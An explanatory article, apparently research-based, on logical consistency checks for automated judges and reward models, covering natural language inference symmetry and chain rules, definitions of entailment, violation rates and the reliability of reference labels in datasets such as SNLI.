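# Logical consistency checks for automated judges and reward models, and the reliability of their reference labels

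## What is a logical consistency check on an automated judge?

A logical consistency check tests whether several verdicts from one automated judge can all be correct together. An automated judge is a model that gives verdicts on text, such as a grade, a preference between two answers, or a finding that a text breaks a rule. Suppose a judge that grades mathematics finds that an answer contradicts a reference solution, but finds no contradiction when the two texts are presented in the opposite order. Order doesn't affect whether two texts contradict each other, so one of the verdicts is wrong. A person can tell this without being given the correct verdict or understanding the mathematics.

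Language models do make this mistake. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues gave models contradictory pairs of sentences about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same when the two sentences were swapped. The verdict changed in 49 of 495 cases. The paper calculates this total as 5 times 93, which is 465, but the share is about one in ten either way. The models were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

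### Judges, reward models and monitors

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a judge as a model that takes one or two pieces of text and an instruction, and returns a label from a small fixed set. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), judges assign benchmark scores, select training data, supply preferences and rewards for further training, and help developers decide whether a model or prompt is fit to deploy.

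A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its outputs. *RRC* (2026), a paper on training with such scores, separates discriminative reward models, which output a single number, from generative ones, which write a judgment in words. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common generative reward model is a language model acting as a judge. Judges and reward models therefore overlap, and the same model may both grade a benchmark and supply training rewards. A monitor is an automated judge that watches another system's outputs for errors or violations.

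Many consistency checks borrow their material from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The grader in the opening example was answering an NLI question. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 sentence pairs by giving crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asking them to write three more. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and offered an example of each label:

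- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors" must be true of the same scene.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true of it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be.

A reference label, or gold label, is the answer that a dataset records as correct, usually chosen by majority vote. For about a tenth of their pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four labels in addition to the original writer's, and recorded a gold label wherever at least three of the five agreed. All five agreed on 58% of those pairs, and on 2% no label reached three votes. A reference label therefore records people's judgments, which can be wrong.

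### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is a judge's agreement with reference labels. Consistency is the agreement of its own verdicts with one another.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge on either count. Suppose nine in ten answers in a test set are correct. A judge that passes every answer matches the labels 90% of the time and has discriminated nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

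κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that passes everything, both equal 0.9 and kappa is zero. That judge is still perfectly consistent, because it always gives the same verdict.

*JudgeSense* mainly scores a judge by the share of items on which it returns the same verdict under two wordings of one instruction. The calculation doesn't use the reference label, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict both times on every item scores a perfect 1.0. Bellibatlu and colleagues intend this, because they treat a judge's stability and its correctness as separate questions. Measurement theory makes a similar distinction between reliability, which is how much a score varies when someone repeats the measurement, and validity, which is whether the score captures what it is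 supposed to capture.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a judge that was highly consistent but not very accurate. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, meaning that it almost always gave the same verdict when shown the same item again. But much of this consistency came from position bias: when every pair of answers appeared in both orders, the rate at which it picked the first answer differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose items have objectively correct labels, it matched 64.5% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.289, the third lowest of 21 judges.

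If all of a judge's verdicts are correct, they satisfy every valid consistency rule. A failed check therefore proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but a judge can pass with any number of wrong verdicts. How much a pass should raise confidence in the judge's accuracy is a harder question, which needs empirical evidence.

If the tested groups of verdicts do not overlap, the number of failures is also a minimum for the number of errors. In each of the 49 mismatches that de Paiva and colleagues found, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The models therefore made at least 49 errors in fewer than a thousand verdicts, an error rate of about 5% or more. This follows from the symmetry of contradiction alone. The check does not set a maximum, because a pair that a model called neutral in both orders would pass even if both verdicts were wrong.

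### The case for testing without an answer key

Answer keys are often missing, and those that exist are often weak. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models are sensitive to small changes of phrasing and their failures can be rare, so gaining real confidence may take tests on millions of inputs, far more than people will ever label. Human annotators also disagree with each other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% in two well-known collections of human preferences between model answers. They also timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who took 10.4 minutes on average to compare two answers from the same capable model. Much of reward-based training requires a judge to tell apart many similar answers from a single model, and no person could keep up.

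For some tasks, nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider models that might come to make better decisions than people, so that human judgment could no longer serve as a standard. They argue that a tester who can't tell whether any single decision is right may still know how the right decisions would have to fit together. In their example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so. If it gives 40%, the tester knows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without waiting for the results.

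Formally, suppose that whenever inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, their true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation Q. Without knowing the true answers, a tester can look for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) break Q. Since the true answers must satisfy Q, at least one of those outputs is wrong. In the grading example, P means that the second question contains the same two texts as the first in reverse order, and Q means that either both verdicts are "contradiction" or neither is.

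Fluri and colleagues tried this on chess engines, forecasts and legal decisions. The method is useful for bail because the right decision is often unknowable. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that suspect would have offended while free. The researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects and wrote ten altered versions of each, making the criminal record plainly better or plainly worse and leaving all other details unchanged. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail to the original suspect and granted it to a version with a worse record. These decisions are inconsistent only if we accept that a worse criminal record, all else being equal, should not help a suspect get bail. Logic alone doesn't require that principle, but few people would reject it.

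The paper states two limits to this argument. A violation does not show which verdict is wrong, and, as in ordinary software testing, finding no violations does not mean there are no errors. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to ten rules of probability. It also measures all violations in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts.

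Software engineers have called the underlying idea metamorphic testing since 1998. When nobody can say what a program should output, they run it on related inputs and check the relation between the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, gathered 191 such relations for language tasks and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. In one test, GPT-4 labeled a natural language inference (NLI) pair neutral, then labeled it an entailment after a paraphrase.

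When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. They attributed most of the false alarms to the limits of applying the method to natural language. The proof that Fluri and colleagues offer requires a rule that always holds for the true answers. If a rule only usually holds, a violation is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

### Repeating, rewording and relating questions

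Consistency checks differ in what changes between one question and the next.

A repetition check gives the judge the same input several times and measures little beyond the noise in its verdicts. In the pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. On 40 prompts, all ten verdicts agreed. On the other ten, roughly one pair of runs in three disagreed, which made the average flip rate over all 50 prompts 6.4%. The overall winner was the same in every run. This was a small test of one judge, but it shows that a temperature of zero does not guarantee a fixed verdict.

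A rewording check asks a judge the same question in different words. In a typical pair from *JudgeSense*, one instruction begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?", and both ask for YES or NO about the same statement. Some of the disagreement between two wordings is noise that would also appear if the instruction were repeated unchanged, so Bellibatlu and colleagues measure agreement in both cases and take the difference. When asked to rate the coherence of 250 summaries, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time if the instruction stayed the same, but only 67% of the time if the wording changed. Fluri and colleagues made a similar comparison for forecasts and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations in their paraphrase test.

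Swapping the order of two candidate answers is also a check of this kind, since the question of which answer is better stays the same. Every rewording check assumes that the new wording asks the same question, and that assumption is its weak point. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent person or model has scored their forty pairs of instructions for equivalence.

The remaining checks use different questions whose correct answers constrain each other, and the word "logical" fits these best. The opening example is one of them, although it looks like a reordering, because swapping a premise and a hypothesis creates a new question, while swapping two candidate answers does not. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but in the other direction the pair is neutral, because the animals might be cows. A contradiction holds in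 both directions, as long as both sentences describe the same scene.

Related questions can also involve more than two texts or more than one rule. A judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A judge that finds that a text breaks one rule should also find that it breaks the rulebook containing that rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that failed to do this when assessing advice on melatonin for a ten-year-old.

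When a judge gives scores, a consistency check may constrain only the direction in which a score changes. Ludwick and Hsiao describe a test that adds a sneer at the residents' association to a neutral paragraph about a neighbourhood programme. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. The expected direction depends on what the judge is scoring. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision, but it should raise a score for coverage if that detail was missing.

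None of these checks needs a reference label to detect a violation, because each compares the judge's own verdicts with each other. Labels are needed to determine which of the conflicting verdicts is wrong, or how often the judge is right overall.

Reference labels can also enter through the way a check is built. A tester can check the symmetry of contradiction without labels by collecting the judge's verdicts on both orders of a pair and comparing them. But if the tester takes pairs that a dataset marks as contradictory, shows the judge only the reversed order, and counts any verdict other than contradiction as a failure, the check becomes an accuracy test that reuses the label from the original order. A wrong label then counts against the judge. This can happen because human annotators also break the symmetry rule. De Paiva and colleagues recall that the people who labelled SICK, another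 NLI dataset, marked contradictions in only one direction without realising it.

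## Which logical rules should a judge's verdicts obey?

Contradiction is the only one of the three NLI labels that must stay the same when the premise and hypothesis are swapped to form a mirrored pair. An entailment can become neutral, as in the example of the dogs and the animals outdoors, and a neutral pair can become an entailment. "A dog is outside" is neutral to "A brown dog is outside", but the second sentence entails the first. If a judge labels a pair and its mirrored pair differently, this proves a mistake only when one of the two labels is contradiction.

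Contradiction symmetry depends on the coreference assumption, the convention that both sentences describe the same people, objects and event.

### Entailment and neutral after a swap

Some papers use the term "symmetric entailment". In the thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), it means that two sentences entail each other and are therefore equivalent; it is not a symmetry rule for entailment. The thesis uses this test to filter paraphrases. A language model rewords a hypothesis, and the new version is accepted only if an NLI model finds entailment in both directions. Equivalence is always symmetric, so when Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT whether two sentences had the same meaning, any change of answer after the sentences were swapped was a mistake.

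Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, use the word "equivalent" too broadly. They replace one word of a sentence with its antonym, and keep the pair if a model returns entailment in both orders or contradiction in both orders. They describe all the surviving pairs as logically equivalent, but one pair on which a model returned contradiction has opposite meanings, with organizations wanting their employees to be safe in one sentence and dangerous in the other.

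The neutral label has caused more confusion. In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) swapped the premise and hypothesis in NLI pairs and scored models against the original labels. They expected accuracy to hold steady for contradiction and neutral, and to fall sharply for entailment. They acknowledged that "I bought books" is neutral to "I bought 5 books", while the second sentence entails the first. They still assumed that neutral labels survive the swap, because most of their six models lost similar amounts of accuracy on neutral and contradictory pairs. This is weak evidence, since accuracy on neutral pairs can fall either because the models make errors or because the swap changes the correct label.

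Their entailment results show why the choice of rule matters. The InferSent model returned entailment for 88% of the entailment pairs and for only 9% after the swap, much as it should. The exception was a model from *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018), which returned entailment for 85% of the original pairs and 86% of the swapped ones. Minervini and Riedel had trained it to follow five logical rules, none of which requires entailment to hold after a swap. A check that required entailment to be symmetric would have ranked this model first, even though treating entailment as symmetric was probably its worst fault.

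The same problem arises when researchers merge neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailment". Jang and Lukasiewicz treat that label as symmetric, but the brown dog is a counterexample too. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) were more careful in *BECEL*, a benchmark of consistency checks. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' dataset of photograph captions, they applied the symmetry rule only to contradictions. For RTE, another dataset, they applied it to every "not entailment" pair, reasoning that RTE's premises are always more specific than its hypotheses. If so, the rule holds there, because a less specific sentence can't entail a more specific one.

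### Three definitions of the labels

Whether a rule is valid depends on what "entails" and "contradicts" mean, and many papers don't define them precisely. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) worked out the rules under three definitions. In the formulas below, a → b means "if a, then b", and is false only when a is true and b is false. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The box □ means "in every possible situation", and the diamond ♢ means "in at least one possible situation".

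| Reading | A entails B | A contradicts B | A is neutral to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ♢(a ∧ b) ∧ ♢(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Possible-premise | ♢a ∧ □(a → b) | ♢a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | □¬a ∨ (♢(a ∧ b) ∧ ♢(a ∧ ¬b)) |

Under the material reading, whether A entails or contradicts B depends only on whether A and B are actually true. Wang and colleagues define entailment and contradiction this way, and reserve neutral for pairs with no clear relation. Blanck and colleagues point out that no pair is then neutral. If A is false, "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are both true, so A both entails and contradicts B. If A is true, it entails B when B is true and contradicts B when B is false.

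The strict reading solves this by considering every possible situation. A entails B if B is true in all the situations where A is true, and A contradicts B if B is false in all of them. The pair is neutral if B is true in some of them and false in others. "Two dogs are running through a field" is neutral to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" because the dogs may or may not be puppies running to catch a stick. This reading is much closer to the instructions for SNLI's crowd workers, which used the word "definitely" for both entailment and contradiction. Blanck and colleagues leave open which situations count as possible, but suggest including only those similar enough to the real world, since the workers could use their knowledge of it.

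The possible-premise reading adds the condition that A entails or contradicts B only if A could be true. Blanck and colleagues call this "existential import" and compare it to Aristotle's syllogisms. They add it because every premise in SNLI is a caption of a real photograph, so if the caption is accurate, at least one situation makes it true.

The three readings support different rules:

| Rule | Material | Strict | Possible-premise |
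|---|---|---|---|
| A entails A | Valid | Valid | Only if A is possible |
| If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | Valid | Valid | Fails if A is possible and B is not |
| If A entails B, then B does not contradict A | Only if A is true | Only if A is possible | Valid |
| If A is neutral to B, then B does not contradict A | No neutral pairs | Valid | Fails if B is possible and A is not |
| If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C | Valid | Valid | Valid |
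| If A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| If A is neutral to B and B entails C, then A does not contradict C | No neutral pairs | Valid | Valid |
| If A is neutral to B and B contradicts C, then A does not entail C | No neutral pairs | Valid | Valid |

### Impossible sentences

The strict and possible-premise readings disagree only about impossible sentences. Let A be "A man is sitting on a bench" and B be "The man is taller than himself". B is never true, so it is false in every situation where A is true. Since A is also possible, A contradicts B under both readings. But when B is the premise and A is the hypothesis, the possible-premise reading doesn't count the pair as a contradiction, because no situation makes B true. The pair is neutral by default, so contradiction symmetry fails under that reading.

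Under the strict reading, contradiction symmetry holds, but B breaks the rule that if one sentence entails another, the second does not contradict the first. B is never true, so every sentence is trivially both true and false in all situations where B is true. B therefore entails and contradicts every sentence, so B entails A even though A contradicts B. Only the possible-premise reading always gives a pair exactly one label.

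All the rules in the table are valid under both definitions if each sentence could be true, so a tester working with ordinary descriptions of scenes can use them without choosing between the definitions.

Mathematics is different because a false mathematical statement is usually also impossible. Suppose a reference solution states that 91 is composite, and a student's answer states that it is prime. Under the possible-premise reading, the solution contradicts the answer, but the answer is neutral to the solution. A judge following this definition could return both verdicts without making a mistake. Under the ordinary meaning of contradiction, that two statements can't both be true, order makes no difference. De Paiva and colleagues assume this symmetry, which most people would accept, and by that standard the mismatches they found among sentences about category theory are still errors. A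 tester can avoid the ambiguity by asking the judge whether both texts could be true together.

Self-entailment is worth testing because even reference labels can violate it. A caption of a real photograph is always possible, so it must entail itself. But Monteiro (2024), in *Logical properties of Natural Language Inference*, found 309 pairs in SNLI's training data whose premise and hypothesis were identical, and only 267 had the reference label entailment. Another 25 were labelled neutral and 17 contradiction. If both copies describe the same scene, those 42 labels are wrong under all three readings.

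### Rules that involve a third sentence

The last four rules in the table come from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). In its example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". The first sentence must therefore contradict the third.

These four chain rules exclude only six of the 27 combinations of labels that three pairs of sentences can receive. If A contradicts B, for example, the rules allow any label for the pair A and C, whatever the relation between B and C.

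To use the chain rules, a tester needs a sentence that is the hypothesis of one pair and the premise of another. SNLI has few of these, because its pairs typically share a premise. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz therefore rewrote two of the rules for BECEL so that both start from the same sentence:

- If A is neutral to B and A contradicts C, then B does not entail C.
- If A entails B and A contradicts C, then B contradicts C.

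The rule about neutral is valid because if B entailed C, then A would be neutral to a sentence that entails C, and by the original chain rule, A could not contradict C.

The rule that begins with an entailment (if A entails B and A contradicts C, then B contradicts C) is invalid. Let A be "A man is asleep on a bench", B be "A man is on a bench" and C be "The man is reading". A entails B and contradicts C, but B is neutral to C because a man on a bench may be reading. The rule fails because B is less specific than A and may leave out the detail that ruled out C. The valid chain rule is that if A entails B, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A. To conclude that B contradicts C, a tester would need B to entail A.

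Jang and colleagues noticed that their rules did not fit several of the sentences, because SNLI's hypotheses are mostly less specific than its premises. They paid three crowd workers to examine each item, and kept it if at least two of them found that the rule held. The filter probably removed many bad items, but it also means that a judge that fails one of the remaining items has disagreed with the crowd workers, and logic alone doesn't prove it wrong. Without such a filter, the rule would count correct verdicts as violations. Wu and Last repeated the rule in 2025 without objection.

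A sound substitute is the rule that if A entails B and A contradicts C, then B does not entail C, provided that A is possible. In any situation where A is true, B is true and C is false, and one such situation is enough to show that B does not entail C. Jang and Lukasiewicz illustrate their version of the check with yes-or-no questions, such as "If a man is fishing, can we conclude that a man is sleeping?" The rule is harmless in this form because "no" covers both neutral and contradiction, so only a verdict of entailment can break it.

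A tester can also use a stricter rule with a shared premise. If A entails B and A is neutral to C, then B must be neutral to C. For example, "A man is asleep on a bench" entails "A man is on a bench" and is neutral to "The man is wearing a hat", so "A man is on a bench" must also be neutral to "The man is wearing a hat". The rule permits only one label, so a judge is less likely to satisfy it by luck.

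Another valid rule is that if A entails B, then A contradicts the negation of B. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "There are no animals outdoors". But if A is neutral to B, it is also neutral to the negation of B, because A leaves both possible. A check that requires the verdict to change after every negation is therefore wrong for neutral pairs. For this reason, BECEL includes only entailments in its negation test for SNLI.

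*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) splits a hypothesis into small claims and compares the verdict on each claim with the verdict on the whole. One of its rules is that if the premise entails the whole, it must entail every part. This rule is valid because the whole entails its parts. Another rule, that if the premise contradicts the whole, it must contradict at least one part, can fail. For example, the premise "Only one of the two children is wearing a hat" contradicts the hypothesis "The boy and the girl are both wearing hats", but it is neutral to each half because either child might be the one with the hat.

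### Testing the definitions on photograph captions

Blanck and colleagues also tried to find out which definition best fits the labels in SNLI. They trained a model on the dataset, tested it on new combinations of sentences, and checked which definition its verdicts agreed with.

Some of the combinations were pairs of SNLI hypotheses with a shared premise. To build the others, which were chains, the researchers gave language models the original SNLI instructions with an existing hypothesis as the caption, and asked for one new sentence for each label. Two versions of Llama and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 each produced 75,000 pairs for training and 30,000 for testing. The researchers chose the DeepSeek pairs for the main experiment, partly because their wording revealed less about the label. Two of the researchers labelled 100 generated and recombined items without seeing the expected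 labels, and their agreed label conflicted with the expected label on nine of them.

They then trained RoBERTa+SE, a small model built for NLI, on SNLI after replacing 75,000 of its pairs with DeepSeek's. It scored 90.7 out of 100 on SNLI's test set, using a measure (macro-averaged F1) that gives each label equal weight. The main results cover only the combinations whose original pairs the model had labelled correctly. For mirrored pairs, its verdicts were:

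| Original label | Pairs | Entailment after swap | Contradiction after swap | Neutral after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3,094 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.1% |
| Contradiction | 3,023 | 0.4% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral | 2,800 | 12.8% | 8.7% | 78.5% |

According to the model, about one entailment in twelve held in both directions, and about one neutral pair in eight became an entailment after the swap. These are only one model's verdicts, but they suggest that most neutral pairs stay neutral, as Wang and colleagues said, and that the exceptions are too common to ignore.

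The contradictory pairs matter most for choosing between the definitions. The strict reading requires the label to be contradiction after the swap, and it was in 79.5% of cases. The possible-premise reading excludes only entailment, which the model avoided in 99.6% of cases. The gap was similar when A entailed B, B contradicted C, and the model labeled the pair with C as the premise and A as the hypothesis. It returned contradiction, as the strict reading requires, in 74.3% of cases, and avoided entailment in 99.9%. Blanck and colleagues conclude that the possible-premise reading fits the model's verdicts better, but say they could not fully separate the two readings.

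The evidence for this conclusion is weak. In both comparisons the possible-premise reading accepts two labels out of three and the strict reading accepts one, so a model that guessed at random would also score twice as well on the possible-premise reading. More seriously, that reading allows a failure of contradiction symmetry only if the original hypothesis is impossible, and false captions in SNLI rarely are. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" describes an ordinary scene that isn't in the photograph. For such pairs both readings require contradiction, so neither explains why a fifth of the mirrored pairs came out neutral.

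A fairer comparison uses only rules that exclude just one label. Three of these are valid only under the strict reading, and the model's verdicts satisfied them in 88.3%, 91.3% and 99.5% of cases. Five are valid only under the possible-premise reading, and the verdicts satisfied them in 95.6% to 99.9% of cases. These rates still favour the possible-premise reading, but the two lowest both involve a neutral original pair that the model wrongly labelled a contradiction after the sentences were reversed. Those pairs may simply be harder for the model.

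A hand analysis by Blanck and colleagues suggests a more ordinary explanation. They examined 50 contradictory pairs that the model had relabelled neutral after the swap, and 50 that it had still labelled contradictory. In 25 of the relabelled pairs, the swap had produced an awkward order, with "The man" in the premise and "A man" in the hypothesis. A reader could take "a man" to be somebody else, and then the sentences would no longer conflict. Only eight of the pairs that stayed contradictory had this order. Another seven of the relabelled pairs could be read as neutral both before and after the swap, so their original labels were doubtful.

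The choice of training data also mattered. Replacing DeepSeek's pairs with pairs from the larger Llama model raised the share of contradictions that survived the swap from 79.5% to 87.3%. Most of the training data was SNLI in both cases, so the definition its annotators had in mind can't explain the difference. The model also relied heavily on clues in the wording. A version given only the hypothesis still scored about 70 on SNLI. After a swap, the hypothesis is an ordinary photograph caption that nobody wrote to fit a label, so many of those clues disappear.

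The model obeyed the four chain rules of Li and colleagues, which are valid under both readings, in 96.8% to 99.7% of cases. An invalid rule could overstate the model's inconsistency. In 2,824 combinations, A entailed B and contradicted C. The model labelled B and C contradictory in 82.1% of them, neutral in 17.5% and an entailment in 0.4%. The unfiltered BECEL rule would count both the neutral and the entailment verdicts as violations, 17.9% in total, while the sound substitute would count only the 0.4% labelled an entailment.

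## How is a check built from inference data, and how do models score?

NLI datasets are convenient for consistency checks because they contain thousands of sentence pairs that people have already labelled. A tester arranges the pairs into groups, asks the judge about each pair, and compares the verdicts within each group. A group for contradiction symmetry contains one pair in both orders, and a group for a chain rule contains the three pairs that three sentences form.

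### Building the check

1. Choose the pairs. For contradiction symmetry, pairs labelled as contradictory are the most useful, because a judge that returns neutral in both orders passes without putting the rule to the test. The labels guide this choice and play no part in the scoring.
2. Form the groups. Swap the two sentences of each pair, or link a pair A and B to a pair B and C and add the pair A and C.
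3. List the verdicts that the rule permits. Two verdicts with three possible labels can combine in nine ways, and contradiction symmetry excludes the four in which exactly one verdict is contradiction.
4. Ask the judge about each item in a new conversation, with the same instruction and settings.
5. Count the groups in which the verdicts form an excluded combination.

The questions must be asked separately so that the judge cannot see its earlier verdict and repeat it. The settings must also stay fixed, because changing them causes additional contradictions. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that contradictions between related answers were about twice as common in four models when the prompt configuration changed between questions.

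Careless parsing of replies can also create violations. De Paiva and colleagues studied mathematical sentences by asking each model for a label and an explanation, then using a script to count keywords in the first sentence of the reply. They treated any reply that was neither entailment nor contradiction as neutral. If a model labels both orders of a sentence pair a contradiction but one reply is worded unusually, this method records one contradiction and one neutral verdict, which looks like a failure of logic. A separate category for unreadable replies would avoid the problem.

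### Turning an inference pair into a grading question

To make a grading question, the tester uses the premise as the reference text and the hypothesis as the answer. For example, the reference could be "Two dogs are running through a field" and the answer "The pets are sitting on a couch". The tester then asks the judge, "Does this answer contradict the reference?" The mirrored question swaps the reference and the answer. If both sentences describe the same scene, the judge should say yes both times.

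The question must be about contradiction, because correctness isn't symmetric. A strict grader could reject "There are animals outdoors" as an incomplete answer when the reference mentions two dogs in a field. The same grader could, without being inconsistent, accept the sentence about the dogs when the reference mentions only animals outdoors.

A yes-or-no question about contradiction also merges entailment and neutral into "no". This doesn't affect tests of contradiction symmetry, but testing the chain rules requires all three labels. The instruction should state the coreference assumption, or the judge may reasonably decide that the dogs and the pets are different animals.

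The words "reference" and "answer" may also affect the verdict. A judge might assume the reference is true and look for faults only in the answer, and the swap can make a false text the reference. Calling the texts "Text 1" and "Text 2" avoids this but makes the test less like real grading. A tester can run both versions. If violations appear only with the grading words, the judge can probably recognise the contradictions and is reacting to the roles.

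### Two violation rates

Li and colleagues defined two rates that can give very different impressions of the same judge. The global violation rate, ρ, is the share of all tested groups in which the verdicts break a rule. The conditional violation rate, τ, is the share of violations among the groups in which the rule's "if" part holds:

ρ = groups that break a rule / all groups

τ = groups that break a rule / groups in which the "if" part of a rule holds

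Contradiction symmetry consists of one rule for each direction, so an "if" part holds whenever the judge returns contradiction in at least one order. Suppose a tester gives a judge 1,000 pairs and their mirrored pairs:

| Where the judge returned contradiction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| In both orders | 120 |
| In one order only | 180 |
| In neither order | 700 |

The judge broke the rule on 180 of the 1,000 pairs, so the global violation rate is 18%. It returned "contradiction" at least once on 300 pairs, so the conditional violation rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%.

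The judge returned contradiction 420 times, twice on each of 120 pairs and once on each of 180. Of these verdicts, 180 (43%) have no matching verdict in the other order. This share differs from the 60% above because it counts verdicts rather than pairs. In general, it equals τ / (2 − τ).

Li and colleagues confuse the two quantities when they describe their main result. They write that if their model, BERT, returned contradiction for a pair in one order, it had about a 60% chance of an inconsistent verdict in the other. In the run for which they give full counts, BERT returned contradiction in both orders for 10,712 pairs and in only one order for 16,091. The conditional violation rate was therefore 60% of the pairs with at least one contradiction verdict. The chance they describe was only 43%, because that is the share of contradiction verdicts that BERT did not repeat in the other order.

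A low global rate may mean only that the judge rarely returns contradiction. If the tester in the example added 1,000 unrelated pairs and the judge called them all neutral, the global rate would fall to 9% while the conditional rate stayed at 60%. The conditional rate can be unreliable when the judge returns contradiction on only a few pairs. For example, a judge that does so on five pairs and fails on two has a rate of 40%. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate both rates and see how much evidence supports them.

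Both rates generalise ordinary error. Li and colleagues treat a reference label as a rule whose "if" part always holds, so the verdict must always match the label. If a test contains only such rules, ρ and τ both equal the share of wrong answers.

### Early results on photograph captions

In the swap test of Wang and colleagues, six NLI models recognised between 71% and 86% of SNLI's contradictory pairs in the original order, and between 58% and 80% after the swap. These accuracy figures give only a range for the violation rate. InferSent, for instance, recognised 85.9% of the contradictions before the swap and 68.2% after it, so its verdict changed for at least 17.7% of the pairs. The rate could be as high as 45.9% if, after the swap, InferSent recognised every pair it had missed before. Finding the actual rate requires comparing the verdicts pair by pair.

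Li and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it on SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of writing. They then tested it on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and their mirrored pairs, which they made by randomly drawing captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, keeping to a single topic within each group. Averaged over three runs, the global violation rate was 18.1% and the conditional rate 59.6%, although the model scored about 90% on SNLI's test set. An LSTM, an older type of network, did slightly better, at 16.8% and 53.6%.

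A tester can make as many pairs as needed from random captions, but these pairs are unusual inputs for NLI because captions of different photographs may be unrelated. If a reader assumes that both captions describe the same scene, many such pairs are contradictory; otherwise they are neutral. Contradiction is symmetric under either convention, but a model without a consistent convention may apply one to the original order and the other after the swap.

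The unusual material probably explains part of the high failure rate. Blanck and colleagues tested a small model on SNLI's contradictory pairs, which people had written to conflict, and it changed its verdict on about 20% of them after the swap. The comparable figure for BERT on random captions is 43%. Both figures start from a contradiction verdict in one order, but the comparison is rough because the models and training also differed. Still, BERT's conditional rate of 60% is clearly a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary NLI pairs.

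The chain rules produced fewer violations overall, with a global rate of 4.5% and a conditional rate of 14.8%, but the rates varied widely between rules. When BERT predicted that A entailed B and B contradicted C, it failed to predict that A contradicted C in 49.6% of cases. When it predicted that A was neutral to B and B entailed C, it broke the rule in only 9.0% of cases. The neutral rule permits two of the three labels for the last pair, so a model is more likely to satisfy it by chance.

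### Training a model to obey the rules

Li and colleagues then trained the model to be more consistent. A model like BERT gives each label a probability. Let c₁ be the probability of contradiction in the original order and c₂ the probability in the mirrored order. The researchers treat the rule "if contradiction in the original order, then contradiction in the mirrored order" as satisfied to the degree min(1, c₂/c₁), and the reverse rule to the degree min(1, c₁/c₂). Multiplying the two gives the smaller probability divided by the larger. The negative logarithm of that fraction is the symmetry loss for the pair:

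loss = |log c₁ − log c₂|

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 give the same loss, even though the model would return some other label in both orders. Because the loss depends on probabilities and not only on verdicts, almost any pair can contribute to training. Early in training, more than 97% of the mirrored pairs produced a symmetry loss, while only 7% to 12% of the caption triples produced a loss for the chain rules.

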